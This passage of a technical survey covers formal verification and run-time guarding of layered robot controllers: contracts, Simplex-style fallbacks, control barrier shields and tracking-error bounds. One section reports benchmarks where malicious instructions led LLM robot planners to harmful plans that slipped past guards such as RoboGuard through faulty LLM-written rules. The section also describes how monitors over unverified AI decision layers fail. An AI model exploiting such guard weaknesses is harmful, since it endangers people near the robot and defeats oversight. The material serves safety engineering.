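In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They first decided what an indoor inspection rover must achieve, then wrote component contracts to ensure it. The rover explores a square grid and visits places that are hotter than expected. They derived three main requirements from an analysis of 25 hazards: the rover never runs out of battery, never hits an obstacle, and visits every hot spot it can reach.

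They wrote these and the more detailed requirements, 28 in total, in FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic. This forces engineers to be precise. For example, one requirement is that if the recharge flag is on, the agent shall immediately choose the charging station as its goal. FRET applies this only at the moment the flag turns on, so the agent could choose a different goal one step later without violating the requirement. FRET explains each formula in words and diagrams to help engineers notice when it differs from what they meant.

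Another tool, CoCoSim, attached the contracts to a model of the rover. The model checker Kind 2 then tested whether the component contracts imply the main requirements.

| Requirement | Result for the whole system |
|---|---|
| Never runs out of battery | Proved in under 20 seconds |
| Visits every reachable hot spot | Proved in minutes for a 3 × 3 grid and hours for 4 × 4; larger grids did not finish |
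| Never hits an obstacle | Not proved, because there was no model of the vision system |

The battery proof was quick because it involved only two components. The hot-spot requirement involved a loop between the agent and the hardware interface, which the checker had to follow through many rounds. For collisions, the team used Event-B, a modelling method with its own prover, to show that the planner never produces a route through a known obstacle. This proof holds for grids of any size but doesn't cover obstacles that the vision system misses.

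Luckcuck and colleagues later applied their own rules to a version of this rover. They could derive that the rover stays at the charger until its battery is full, but not that the battery never runs out. They explain that CoCoSim starts with the desired property, whereas their method derives whatever the contracts imply. They see this as an advantage of their method because it may reveal unexpected behaviour.

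For the requirements that matter most, starting with the desired property is safer than starting with the rules. If the team had used a model checker to test whether the waste-store contracts imply that the robot inspects every waypoint, it should have returned a run in which the robot never arrives. The team could then have corrected the navigation contract. Engineers can still use the rules afterwards to look for unexpected consequences.

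Bourbouh and colleagues also had several models of the same rover and had to check by hand that they agreed. They combined the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. It records what each proof depends on, including unverified assumptions, such as that the rover knows its position. The team describes this work as largely ad hoc, and it needed close cooperation between experts on the different tools. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes automating part of it with a plugin that turns results from the probabilistic model checker PRISM into assurance arguments and regenerates them when the specifications or results change.

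### Computing the combined contract

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti, a tool that automates some of the work of combining contracts, to contracts that involve time. These contracts can state what is true at the start, what is always true, and what happens infinitely often. Given two components, Pacti computes a contract for the pair that refers only to what is visible from outside.

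To do this, Pacti has to remove the internal variables. Suppose the contracts share an internal variable y. If the second component assumes φ, and Γ describes what is already known about y, the pair needs the outside world to satisfy

∀y (Γ → φ)

φ must hold for every value of y that Γ allows. For guarantees, Pacti instead uses ∃y (Γ ∧ φ), which keeps everything that Γ and φ together imply about the other variables.

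The team's example is automatic emergency braking. A supervisor measures the distance d to an obstacle and commands a speed u. When d is above 15 metres, the situation is "clear", and the supervisor may command any speed from d/10 to d/5 metres per second. But the vehicle component assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 metres per second. The internal variable is u, so the condition on the outside world is

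∀u (d/10 ≤ u ≤ d/5 → u ≥ 2)

The lowest speed the supervisor may command is d/10, so this holds exactly when d is at least 20. Pacti therefore adds the assumption that the distance is at least 20 metres whenever the situation is clear. Neither of the original contracts contains this condition.

Distances between 15 and 20 metres count as clear but break the new assumption, so the combined contract guarantees nothing once the supervisor measures a distance in that range. At 20 metres, the contracts allow the car at most 4.5 metres per second, and the steps are one second apart, so the car can't cross the range between two measurements. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an ordinary approach to a stationary obstacle, which is what emergency braking is for. Many of the numbers are only illustrative, but real components could easily have such a mismatch, and it is hard to see by reading the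 contracts separately. Here the designers could fix it by having the supervisor command at least 2 metres per second when the situation is clear.

Pacti can also compute the contract of a missing component. In the same example, the target is to leave at least 1 metre of clearance after the next second, so the car's speed must be at most d − 1. The car may drive up to half a metre per second faster than commanded, so Pacti calculates that the supervisor must never command more than d − 1.5. The calculations for this example took less than a second in total.

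Larger problems can take much longer. In one family of tests, the time rose from 0.06 seconds with two internal variables to 27 seconds with six and more than ten minutes with eight. Pacti's answers are also sound but not always exact. An assumption may be stricter than necessary, or a guarantee weaker than the components could support. In random tests, the computed assumptions were exact in about 35% of the nontrivial cases and the guarantees in about 79%.

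For the waste-store robot, the target would be to inspect every waypoint unless the radiation is dangerous, and the missing component would be navigation. An exact answer would have to include a guarantee that the robot arrives. Someone would first have to rewrite the RCL contracts, because Pacti doesn't accept the form they use for guarantees that something "eventually" happens after each input.

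## Guarding an unverified decision layer at run time

A contract for a decision layer is useful only if engineers can show that the layer satisfies it. They usually can't when a neural network or a language model makes the decisions, because it has no explicit beliefs or plans for a tool like AJPF to inspect, and tests cover only a few of the situations it will face. Run-time guarding avoids this problem by adding a small, verified program that takes over before a bad decision can cause harm.

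*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

Another of Sha's examples is sorting a list with a fast program that nobody has managed to verify. A verified wrapper lets the program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however the fast program does its sorting.

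This is useful for robots because the proof doesn't depend on how the decision layer works, so it still holds even if a company replaces its neural network every week. It is also much easier to prove that a robot can brake in time than that a network will always choose to. The Boeing 777 already has a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one derived from the 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

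### The Simplex architecture

Sha and colleagues developed this idea into the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- **Advanced controller:** the unverified software that normally runs the machine. It can include the whole decision layer.
- **Fallback controller:** simpler, verified software that keeps the machine safe, often by giving up the task.
- **Decision module:** a verified program that checks at regular intervals which of the two should be in control.

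The decision module needs to know which states the fallback can still recover from. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set R of recoverable states. Every state in R meets the safety requirements, and if the fallback takes over in R, the machine stays in R. A car moving at full speed one metre from a wall hasn't crashed, but its state isn't in R because the fallback can't stop it in time.

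It isn't enough for the current state to be in R, because the advanced controller will keep control until the next check, Δ seconds later. Let Reach(s, Δ) be all the states that the machine could get to from state s within that time, whatever the advanced controller commands. The switching rule is:

- if Reach(s, Δ) ⊆ R, leave the advanced controller in control
- otherwise, switch to the fallback

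Suppose the machine is in R at one check. If the advanced controller keeps control, the machine is still in R at the next check, because it can't leave R in that time. If the fallback takes over, it keeps the machine in R. By induction, a machine that starts in R never leaves it. The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller beyond physical limits, such as the machine's maximum acceleration.

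The proof also assumes that the guard works. Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the guard, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the design is meant to tolerate. A language model that uses up the memory of a shared computer could violate the first two conditions without sending a bad command.

### A robot approaching a wall

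Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall, at distance d and speed v. It can accelerate at A at most, and the fallback brakes at b. The robot needs v²/2b metres to stop, so it is in R if d > v²/2b. In the worst case, it accelerates until the next check and only then brakes. The switching rule therefore gives the cruise control formula, with a stationary leader and Δ as the reaction time. The advanced controller may keep control only if

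d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AΔ²/2 + Δv)

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives a KeYmaera proof that a robot following this rule never hits a stationary obstacle, even if it drives in curves.

For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with A = 1 and b = 2 metres per second squared, needs 1 metre to stop. If the guard checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to brake once the distance is 1.31 metres or less. If it checks only every 0.5 seconds, it has to brake at 2.69 metres, so it interferes much more often.

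If the obstacle can move towards the robot at up to 1 metre per second, the distance for the faster guard rises from 1.31 to 2.46 metres. The guarantee also weakens. The robot will have stopped before any contact, but the obstacle may still run into it.

### SOTER and handing control back

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned Simplex into a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies the two controllers, the period Δ and tests for the switching conditions, and the compiler generates the decision module.

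SOTER looks two periods ahead, because the fallback also runs at intervals and may not act for up to Δ seconds after the switch. In the wall example, it would brake at 1.63 metres. It returns control to the advanced controller only in a smaller "safer" set of states, from which no command can take the robot out of the safe set within two periods.

Desai and colleagues proved that the robot always stays in the safe set if the fallback can keep it there from every state in the set. They need a further condition to show that the advanced controller eventually gets control back, and simple braking doesn't meet it. A robot that stops one centimetre from the wall is safe, but with the numbers above it must be three centimetres away before the advanced controller can take over again, so it will stay there forever unless the fallback can also reverse.

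Returning control too early can also make a machine unstable, because quick alternation between two controllers can destabilize it even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum time under the fallback before each return.

SOTER can also combine several guards. If each guard meets its conditions and no two write to the same output, all their safety properties hold together. Desai and colleagues used this for a surveillance drone, with separate guards for the route planner, the motion controller and the battery. They report that the drone stayed safe in simulation and in real flights, including when third-party software misbehaved. But they assumed fixed and known obstacles, no wind, and an accurate estimate of the drone's state. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later brought the framework to the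 Robot Operating System in *SOTER on ROS* (2020) and tested it on several simulated robots.

Sometimes the best fallback is too complicated to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks during operation instead of verifying the fallback in advance. In such designs, the guard checks a whole sequence of proposed commands before accepting it. If the check fails or takes too long, the machine follows a stored sequence that has already passed. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s, and the team proved that the aircraft could not collide even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

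### Shields that correct single actions

A shield leaves the advanced controller in charge and blocks or changes only its unsafe actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a shield for small violations and switching to the fallback for serious ones. If the actions are discrete, a shield can enforce rules written in temporal logic while a policy (a program that chooses actions) is still learning.

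For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The shield sends the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

h′ ≥ −αh

Here h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If the robot near the wall receives speed commands, we can set h = d. Then h′ = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αd, which keeps the robot from ever reaching the wall, whatever command the policy outputs. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second when 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second when half a metre away.

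This proof assumes that the robot reaches each commanded speed immediately. To stay at the limit v = αd, the robot must decelerate at α²d, which is 3 m/s² at a distance of 3 metres, but the brakes in the example can provide only 2 m/s². Engineers therefore need a smaller α or a function h that includes the braking distance.

### ModelPlex monitors

ModelPlex generates the guard's checks from a hybrid program already proved safe. It starts from the formula ⟨α⟩(x⁺ = x), where α is now one round of the program and x⁺ stands for the values the robot measures afterwards. The formula means that the model could have produced the measured change. A proof procedure turns this formula into arithmetic the robot can evaluate while driving.

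For the stop-sign program described earlier, the check on decisions reduces to

a⁺ = −b ∨ (far ∧ a⁺ = A)

The new acceleration must be either full braking or A, and A is allowed only while the car is far enough from the sign. If the decision layer proposes anything else, the fallback brakes instead. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) defines a fallback as any program whose outputs all pass this check, and braking always passes.

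A second check compares the robot's motion with the model. If the floor is wet and the robot decelerates at less than b, this check raises an alarm. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, this is an advantage over ordinary Simplex monitors, which check only the control decisions. As long as both checks pass, the safety theorem applies to the real machine. Monitors generated from RCL contracts have no such proof. The wet-floor alarm may still come too late, however, because the fallback's stopping distance was calculated for a dry floor.

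### What the aviation standard requires

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM International, covers such guards. It was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but one of its examples is a system already in service on US Air Force F-16s. In that example, the pilot is the unverified component. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot.

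The designer has to establish where the guard works. For each fallback, this means finding all the operating conditions in which it can keep the aircraft safe, and for each monitor, all those in which it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is then

(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

where the Fs are the sets for the fallbacks and the Ms the sets for the monitors. The aircraft may use the system only within this coverage. Taken alone, the formula is too generous, because it includes conditions in which the monitor's warning comes too late for the available fallback. A separate requirement fills this gap by making the designer account for all delays, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

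The standard also requires that:

- the fallback has an output ready at the moment of the switch
- the fallback uses only data that the system has checked
- exactly one source controls the output at any time
- switching doesn't cause harmful jolts

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, add in *ASTM F3269* that the guard needs the same level of assurance that the unverified function would have needed. If a wrong decision could destroy the aircraft, the guard has to meet the strictest level. Verifying the guard still takes less work because it is simpler than the function.

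ASTM also advises designers not to use a guard as a substitute for good design of the unverified part. This advice conflicts with the claim that the decision layer doesn't need verification, and I think ASTM is right.

Suppose a takeover fails once in 10,000 times, perhaps because a sensor is dirty. If the decision layer needs one takeover a month, we can expect a failure about every 800 years, but if it needs a hundred a day, we can expect one about every 100 days.

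### Language-model planners above a guard

A language model can produce a dangerous plan that involves no collision, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. The guard therefore needs rules about what actions mean as well as rules about distances.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a task before the robot starts and then monitors the robot as it works. On a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones. Its deferral rate (tasks it neither accepted nor rejected) was 9.2%. Language models acting as judges also accepted no unsafe tasks, but they deferred too many safe ones to be practical. Experiments on a real robot tested the monitoring stage.

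The rules can be wrong. An earlier guard, RoboGuard, has a language model write the safety rules in temporal logic and then checks each plan against them. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reports that, in tests with malicious instructions, every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because the language model had written an incorrect rule, which the check then enforced correctly.

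On one of the two benchmarks, refusing everything was the correct response, and all the guards had task success above 80%. On the other, called Compound, refusing everything wasn't enough, and task success fell to between 16% and 20% for RoboGuard and two other guards, which still let some attacks through. The paper's own method, RuleGraph, stopped every attack on both benchmarks and kept task success at 83.5% on Compound. These results come from tests of a planner and don't prove how a robot would behave.

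*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns more generally that if the switching decision involves uncertainty, it may need a complex program of its own, which can be at least as hard to assure as the one it guards. A guard against hitting a wall needs only one inequality, but a guard for household tasks may need another language model. Fisher told Muehlhauser that a program that decides what a robot may do can be seen as an additional decision-making agent. Engineers could then verify it with the methods for agents, if it is small enough.

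### Learned policies on robot arms

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and directly produces a robot's movements. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put a shield below one such model, π0.5. The shield uses depth sensors to map occupied space and computes a control barrier function from the map. It protects the whole arm and any object in the gripper.

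They compared it in simulation with the shield from *VLSA* (2025), which protects only the end of the arm. Each row covers 1,600 attempts at tasks among obstacles:

| Shield | Completed the task | Avoided collisions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

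Both shields increased task success overall, because many collisions in these tests also cause the task to fail. But VLPSA completed fewer tasks than VLSA, and on tasks with varied target objects it reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some of these failures happened when the shield pushed the arm off its path and the network then directed it to pick up an object that the shield blocked it from touching.

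The arm still collided in 8.8% of attempts, although the theory allows no collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to obstacles the sensors never saw, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and a simulator that sometimes registered contact with invisible geometry. The theorem's assumptions were false in these cases, so the collisions don't contradict it. The team also ran the shield on a real Franka arm, which put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. These demonstrations succeeded, but there were too few to give a collision rate.

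A guard that brakes the robot can interfere less with its task than one that steers it away. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that slows the robot along the path the network has already planned, which keeps the network's inputs similar to its training data. In simulation and in three real tasks with people nearby, this guard kept task success at its usual level and outperformed shields such as control barrier functions by up to 68%. A guard that disrupts the planner above it is one case of the wider problem of feedback between the layers.

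### What the guard cannot supply

The fallback in Sha's sorting example finishes the job, but a robot's fallback usually doesn't. A robot that brakes in front of a wall is safe, but it hasn't delivered its parcel, and it never will if its planner keeps choosing the same blocked route. Wilkinson and colleagues saw similar failures when the task needed a long detour and the network kept proposing a short, unsafe movement. The Simplex proof covers only safety, so showing that the robot will complete its task still requires evidence about the decision layer.

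The guard also needs a fallback that works in every state the machine can enter. For a slow indoor robot, stopping is usually enough. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must close any gap in coverage with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid the aircraft to operate there. Their examples include a cargo drone whose fallback ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. This protects people on the ground, but the delivery fails and the aircraft may be lost. Such restrictions can remove much of the benefit of a capable decision layer.

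A third weakness is that the guard often uses the same sensors as the decision layer. Suppose the sensor in the wall example reads 10 centimetres too far. At a reading just above 1.31 metres, the guard lets the robot accelerate for one more period, and the robot then hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second despite full braking. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can subtract it from every reading, but this doesn't help with a glass wall that the sensor can't detect. ASTM requires checks on the data, such as whether different measurements agree, but these can miss an error that affects all the sensors in the same way.

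Learned guards make it easy to measure how much a guard's performance depends on perception. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares guards that receive the simulator's true state with guards that receive camera images and language. The guards with the true state completed more tasks, with similar or fewer collisions. Those using images still had high collision rates on two tasks, grabbing and wiping. Asking whether learned perception can be reliable enough means asking whether the machine's beliefs about its surroundings are true.

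### One network from camera to motors

When one network turns images directly into movements, there is no separate decision layer to inspect. Engineers can't state the cruise control property □(A accelerate → B safe), because the network stores no belief "safe". But its commands still have to pass to the motors, so a guard can intercept them at the network's output, which becomes the new boundary between the layers. In the experiments on the Franka arm, the network produced 16 actions at a time, ten times a second, and the shield adjusted the motion 150 times a second.

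At this boundary, engineers can guarantee limits on position, speed and distance, but they can't establish why the robot moved or whether it followed the instruction. The guard also needs its own abstraction layer, because it can't take a statement such as "the path is clear" from the network. Wilkinson and colleagues built theirs from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras.

Grasping makes it difficult to keep the guard independent. A shield that prevents all contact would also prevent the robot from picking anything up, so it has to allow contact with the target object. Wilkinson and colleagues use a learned object detector to find the target and remove it from the map of obstacles. If the detector misidentifies a person's hand as the target, the shield will let the arm touch the hand.

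*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the target from the policy network's own attention, the weights that show which parts of the image most influence its output. The shield then treats every other object as an obstacle. This method needs no separate detector, but if the network selects the wrong object, the shield doesn't protect that object when the arm reaches for it.

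## Whether guarantees survive feedback and different speeds

A planner sends commands to a controller, and the resulting motion determines what the planner measures and commands next. Because of this loop, each layer's proof usually depends on the other layer. The planner's proof assumes the machine follows its commands, and the controller's proof assumes the commands are feasible. The layers also run at different speeds. A planner may decide twice a second, while the controller acts almost continuously, and the machine can hit something between two decisions.

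### How two true statements lead to a false conclusion

Suppose engineers prove two statements about a warehouse robot:

- **Planner:** if the robot is always on its route, every command is feasible.
- **Controller:** if every command is feasible, the robot is always on its route.

Both statements are true of a robot that is always on its route, but they are also true of one that starts away from its route, receives commands it can't follow, and so never gets back. So they don't prove that the robot stays on its route. "P implies Q" and "Q implies P" together show only that P and Q are both true or both false. The rules for RCL contracts avoid this circular reasoning by not allowing two contracts to depend on each other, but that excludes most robots.

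A better solution is to say when each thing happens:

- The robot is on its route at step 0.
- If the robot is on its route at step k, the command at step k is feasible.
- If the robot is on its route at step k and the command is feasible, the robot is on its route at step k + 1.

The conclusion now follows by induction. The robot is on its route at step 0, so the first command is feasible, so the robot is on its route at step 1, and so on. The reasoning is no longer circular because each assumption is about something that has already happened.

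For software that runs in discrete steps, a computer can do part of this work. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) presents a method that gives each component a contract and searches for an invariant that shows the component meets it. Together, these invariants form an invariant for the whole system. Dardik and Kang applied the method, with some human help, to an industrial database protocol that no existing automatic tool could handle. None of their examples involve physical motion.

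Continuous motion is harder because it has no next step. For example, suppose a component's output x starts at zero and grows at the rate x′ = √w, where w is its input. The component meets the contract that if its input has been zero up to some moment, so has its output. Connecting the output back to the input gives x′ = √x. The output may then stay at zero, but it may also follow x = t²/4, which satisfies the same equation. In that case the output leaves zero even though the component still meets its contract, and there is no first moment at which the output is nonzero.

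Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, distinguish weak from strong satisfaction of a contract. A component weakly satisfies its contract if its guarantee holds for as long as its assumption does. This is enough when information flows only one way between components. Components in a feedback loop need strong satisfaction, which means roughly that the guarantee continues to hold for a short time after the assumption was last known to hold. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2018) had reached the same conclusion for purely discrete and purely continuous systems in *On the Composition of Discrete and Continuous-time Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Invariance*.

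This short extra time takes the place of the next step. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses a fixed length δ and applies induction to the intervals from nδ to (n + 1)δ. The length has to be fixed because if it could shrink from half a second to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, the proof would never get past the first second.

Induction over time doesn't justify circular liveness claims. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and each satisfies the contract "if the other robot eventually goes through, so do I". Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. A proof that they get through needs either a measure of progress, such as a distance that keeps shrinking, or a rule about who goes first.

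### Staying within a known distance of the plan

The simplest sound way to join the layers is a tracking-error bound. The planner keeps its plans within a stated speed limit, which it can do without assuming anything about the controller. For every plan within that limit, the controller keeps the robot within e metres of the planned position. The planner then treats every obstacle as e metres larger on every side than it is.

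For example, a round robot with a radius of 0.3 metres drives along a corridor 2 metres wide. If e is 0.2 metres, the planner keeps the robot's planned centre at least 0.5 metres from each wall, which leaves a strip 1 metre wide for the planned centre. The real centre is at most 0.2 metres from the planned one, so it is at least 0.3 metres from each wall, and the robot doesn't hit either wall. To be sure that the robot ends up inside a target area, the planner also has to shrink that area by e.

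The value of e has to come from a proof about the controller. Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, give one that is short enough to follow. Let z be the planned position, v the planned velocity, x the robot's real position and y its real velocity. The planner can change v instantly, but the real robot can only accelerate. In the simplest version, the controller sets the acceleration to

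u = v/2 − (x − z)/2 − y

To show that the robot stays close to the plan, they combine the position error and the velocity in a single quantity:

Q = |x − z|² + |x − z + 2y|²

With this controller, Q changes at the rate −Q − 2(x − z)·v. Since |x − z| is at most √Q, this rate is at most √Q(2v_max − √Q), where v_max is the highest planned speed. Q therefore decreases whenever √Q is greater than 2v_max. A robot that starts at rest at the planned position has Q = 0, so √Q never exceeds 2v_max, and neither does the distance between the robot and the planned position. The bound e is therefore 2v_max, the farthest the planned position can move in two seconds. The robot must be able to accelerate at 1.5v_max per second.

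For the robot in the corridor, this gives:

| Highest planned speed | Tracking error e | Narrowest usable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m | 2.2 m |

At 0.4 metres per second, the planner can't use the 2-metre corridor, although the robot is only 0.6 metres wide. The robot would be safe but make no progress. A loose bound therefore reduces liveness rather than safety, and engineers can recover some of the lost liveness with a better controller or a slower plan.

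### Approximate simulation

In theories of layered control, each layer often has its own model of the machine. The top layer may use a map of regions, the middle layer may treat the machine as a point that moves at a chosen velocity, and the bottom layer may model the forces on the real machine. Engineers then have to show that each lower layer can carry out the plans of the layer above it.

Approximate simulation is a precise version of this requirement. A detailed model approximately simulates a rough one with precision δ if, from matching starting states, it can follow every path of the rough model while staying within δ of it. Exact simulation would require identical paths, which is impossible here because a real robot can't change its velocity instantly. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems*, show how to calculate such relations for linear systems,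 along with the interface, the rule that turns an input for the rough model into an input for the detailed one. In the corridor example, the formula for u is the interface.

Fainekos and colleagues use the relation to transfer more than collision avoidance. One of their tasks is to visit area 2, then area 3, then area 4, and then return to area 1 while avoiding areas 2 and 3. They enlarge the areas to avoid by δ, shrink the areas to visit by δ, and divide the remaining space into 40 cells. Standard model-checking methods then find a sequence of cells that completes the task. Their theorem shows that if the planned path satisfies the temporal formula with the adjusted areas, the real path satisfies the original formula, including both the safety and the liveness parts of the task.

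However, this model leaves out disturbances such as wind. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) calls this omission the key weakness of the standard theory, and extends the theory to include disturbances to the real machine. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) loosens the definition of the simulation relation to allow larger differences between the two models.

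### FaSTrack

The FaSTrack method (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates the bound for machines with more complicated dynamics and accounts for disturbances from the start. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) give the full theory in a longer paper.

The calculation treats tracking as a pursuit game between two players. One controls the detailed model of the machine and tries to keep it close to the planner's simple model. The other controls the simple model and the wind, and tries to increase the distance. The tracking-error bound is the largest distance that can occur when both play perfectly. This is a worst case, since real planners don't try to escape, so the bound holds for every plan and engineers can calculate it before they know anything about the surroundings.

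The game also provides a controller, which the machine must use at the edge of the bound, looking up the best move in a stored table. Well inside the bound, it can use any controller, for example one that saves fuel. The planner continues from the simple model's position, not the machine's measured one. If a programmer reset the plan to the measured position at every step, the machine's speed might not match the new plan, and the proven bound might no longer hold.

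Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In one test, a car model with five variables, including speed and turning rate, followed a simpler model with three. The calculated bound on the tracking error was 0.065 units of distance, and the actual error stayed below 0.05 when the car used the controller from the game. In another, a quadrotor following a plan in worst-case wind stayed within its bound of 0.9 metres. However, a planner that keeps 0.9 metres from every obstacle can't use a gap narrower than 1.8 metres.

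The calculation for the car took about 23 hours, but while driving, the car needed only 66 milliseconds to plan and 2 to look up the control. This way of solving the game can handle only about five variables unless the problem splits into smaller parts, as the quadrotor's did. The proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the simulated car updated its control 15 times a second. The team leaves this difference to other methods, so engineers would have to add a margin for it.

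The vehicle also has to detect obstacles early enough. Its sensors need a range of at least the tracking-error bound plus the distance the plan can cover in one planning step.

### A contract between a slow planner and a fast controller

Takayama and colleagues deal directly with the difference in speed. Their planner measures the machine at regular intervals of T_s seconds and sends the controller a target, which stays constant until the next measurement. The two contracts are:

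| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, at each measurement | The machine's state differs from the planner's prediction by at most ε_E | The new target differs from the previous one by at most r̄, and the machine gets closer to the goal until it is within a distance that depends on ε_E |
| Controller, during each interval | Disturbances stay within known limits, and the target has changed by at most r̄ | The machine stays within its safety limits throughout, and ends the interval within ε_L of the target |

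Three conditions join the contracts:

- **Downward refinement:** the planner's guarantee about its targets implies the controller's assumption about them.
- **Upward refinement:** if the machine ended the last interval within ε_L of its target, the planner's prediction was wrong by at most ε_E.
- **Timing:** T_s is at least as long as the settling time, which is how long the controller needs to bring the machine close to a new target.

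The remaining error near the goal also has to be smaller than the error that the specification allows.

The proof is an induction over the intervals. The planner limits the change in its target whether or not its predictions are accurate, so the controller's assumption holds from the start. The controller has enough time to settle close to the target by the end of the interval. The next prediction error is therefore small, and the planner's proof that it approaches the goal applies for another step. Because the target is constant during each interval, neither layer depends on a result that the other is still calculating.

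The planner's optimisation problem also has to remain solvable. The team assumes that if it has a solution at one measurement, it has one at the next, provided the prediction error is at most ε_E. If there is no solution, the planner repeats its last target, which keeps the machine safe but stops its progress until the problem is solvable again.

The liveness proof has a small gap. The specification requires the machine to stay near its goal at all times after some moment, but the proof covers only the moments of measurement. Engineers can close the gap by adding the largest possible movement between measurements to the error.

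### Why safety can depend on one layer and liveness needs both

In this design, the controller keeps the machine within its safety limits whatever target it receives, so a faulty planner can't make the machine unsafe. Liveness needs both layers, because the machine won't get where it needs to go if the planner never changes its target or the controller doesn't follow the planner's targets, even if the other layer works perfectly.

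Safety here depends on the controller alone only because the controller has built-in safety limits, which are fixed upper and lower bounds on quantities such as voltage and current. The controller in FaSTrack has no information about obstacles. It keeps the machine near the plan even if the plan leads into a wall, so avoiding collisions requires both layers. The same is true of the robot in the corridor. To make its safety independent of the planner, engineers would have to give the lower layer its own map of the walls.

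### Changing the target instead of the motor command

Shields that adjust motor commands also keep a machine within its limits whatever the planner does, but they can invalidate the planner's model. Suppose a planner commands a robot to move 1 metre and predicts that it will be within 0.1 metres of that target at the next measurement. A shield slows the motors to keep the robot below its speed limit, so the robot moves only 0.4 metres in that time. The robot is safe, but it is 0.6 metres from the target, so the planner's assumption is false and the proof that the robot reaches its goal no longer applies. The proof about the controller doesn't apply either, because the motors received different commands from the ones the controller sent.

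Takayama and colleagues use a reference governor instead. It sits between the planner and the controller and moves an intermediate target gradually towards the planner's target. The controller and motors work exactly as before, so the proof about them still holds. The governor moves its target g according to

g′ = κ · max(0, Γ(g) − V) · ρ

Here V measures how far the machine is from g, and Γ(g) is the largest value of V at which the machine is certain to be within its limits. The direction ρ points mainly towards the planner's target, and κ is a positive constant that sets the speed.

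When the machine lags too far behind, V reaches Γ(g) and the target stops moving. The controller then brings the machine closer to the target, V falls, and the target can move again. V cannot exceed Γ(g), because when they are equal, Γ(g) is constant and V is decreasing. This holds for every command from the planner, as long as the disturbances are small enough for the controller to reduce the error.

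Even with the governor, the robot won't reach a target 1 metre away in one interval if the limits allow it to move only 0.4 metres in that time. But engineers can calculate how long the intermediate target takes to reach the planner's target, include this in the settling time and choose T_s accordingly. This works only if the planner's target lies some distance inside the limits and the governor has enough margin to keep moving the intermediate target. If the planner's target is outside the limits, the machine stays safe but stops short of the target.

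### The battery and the supercapacitor

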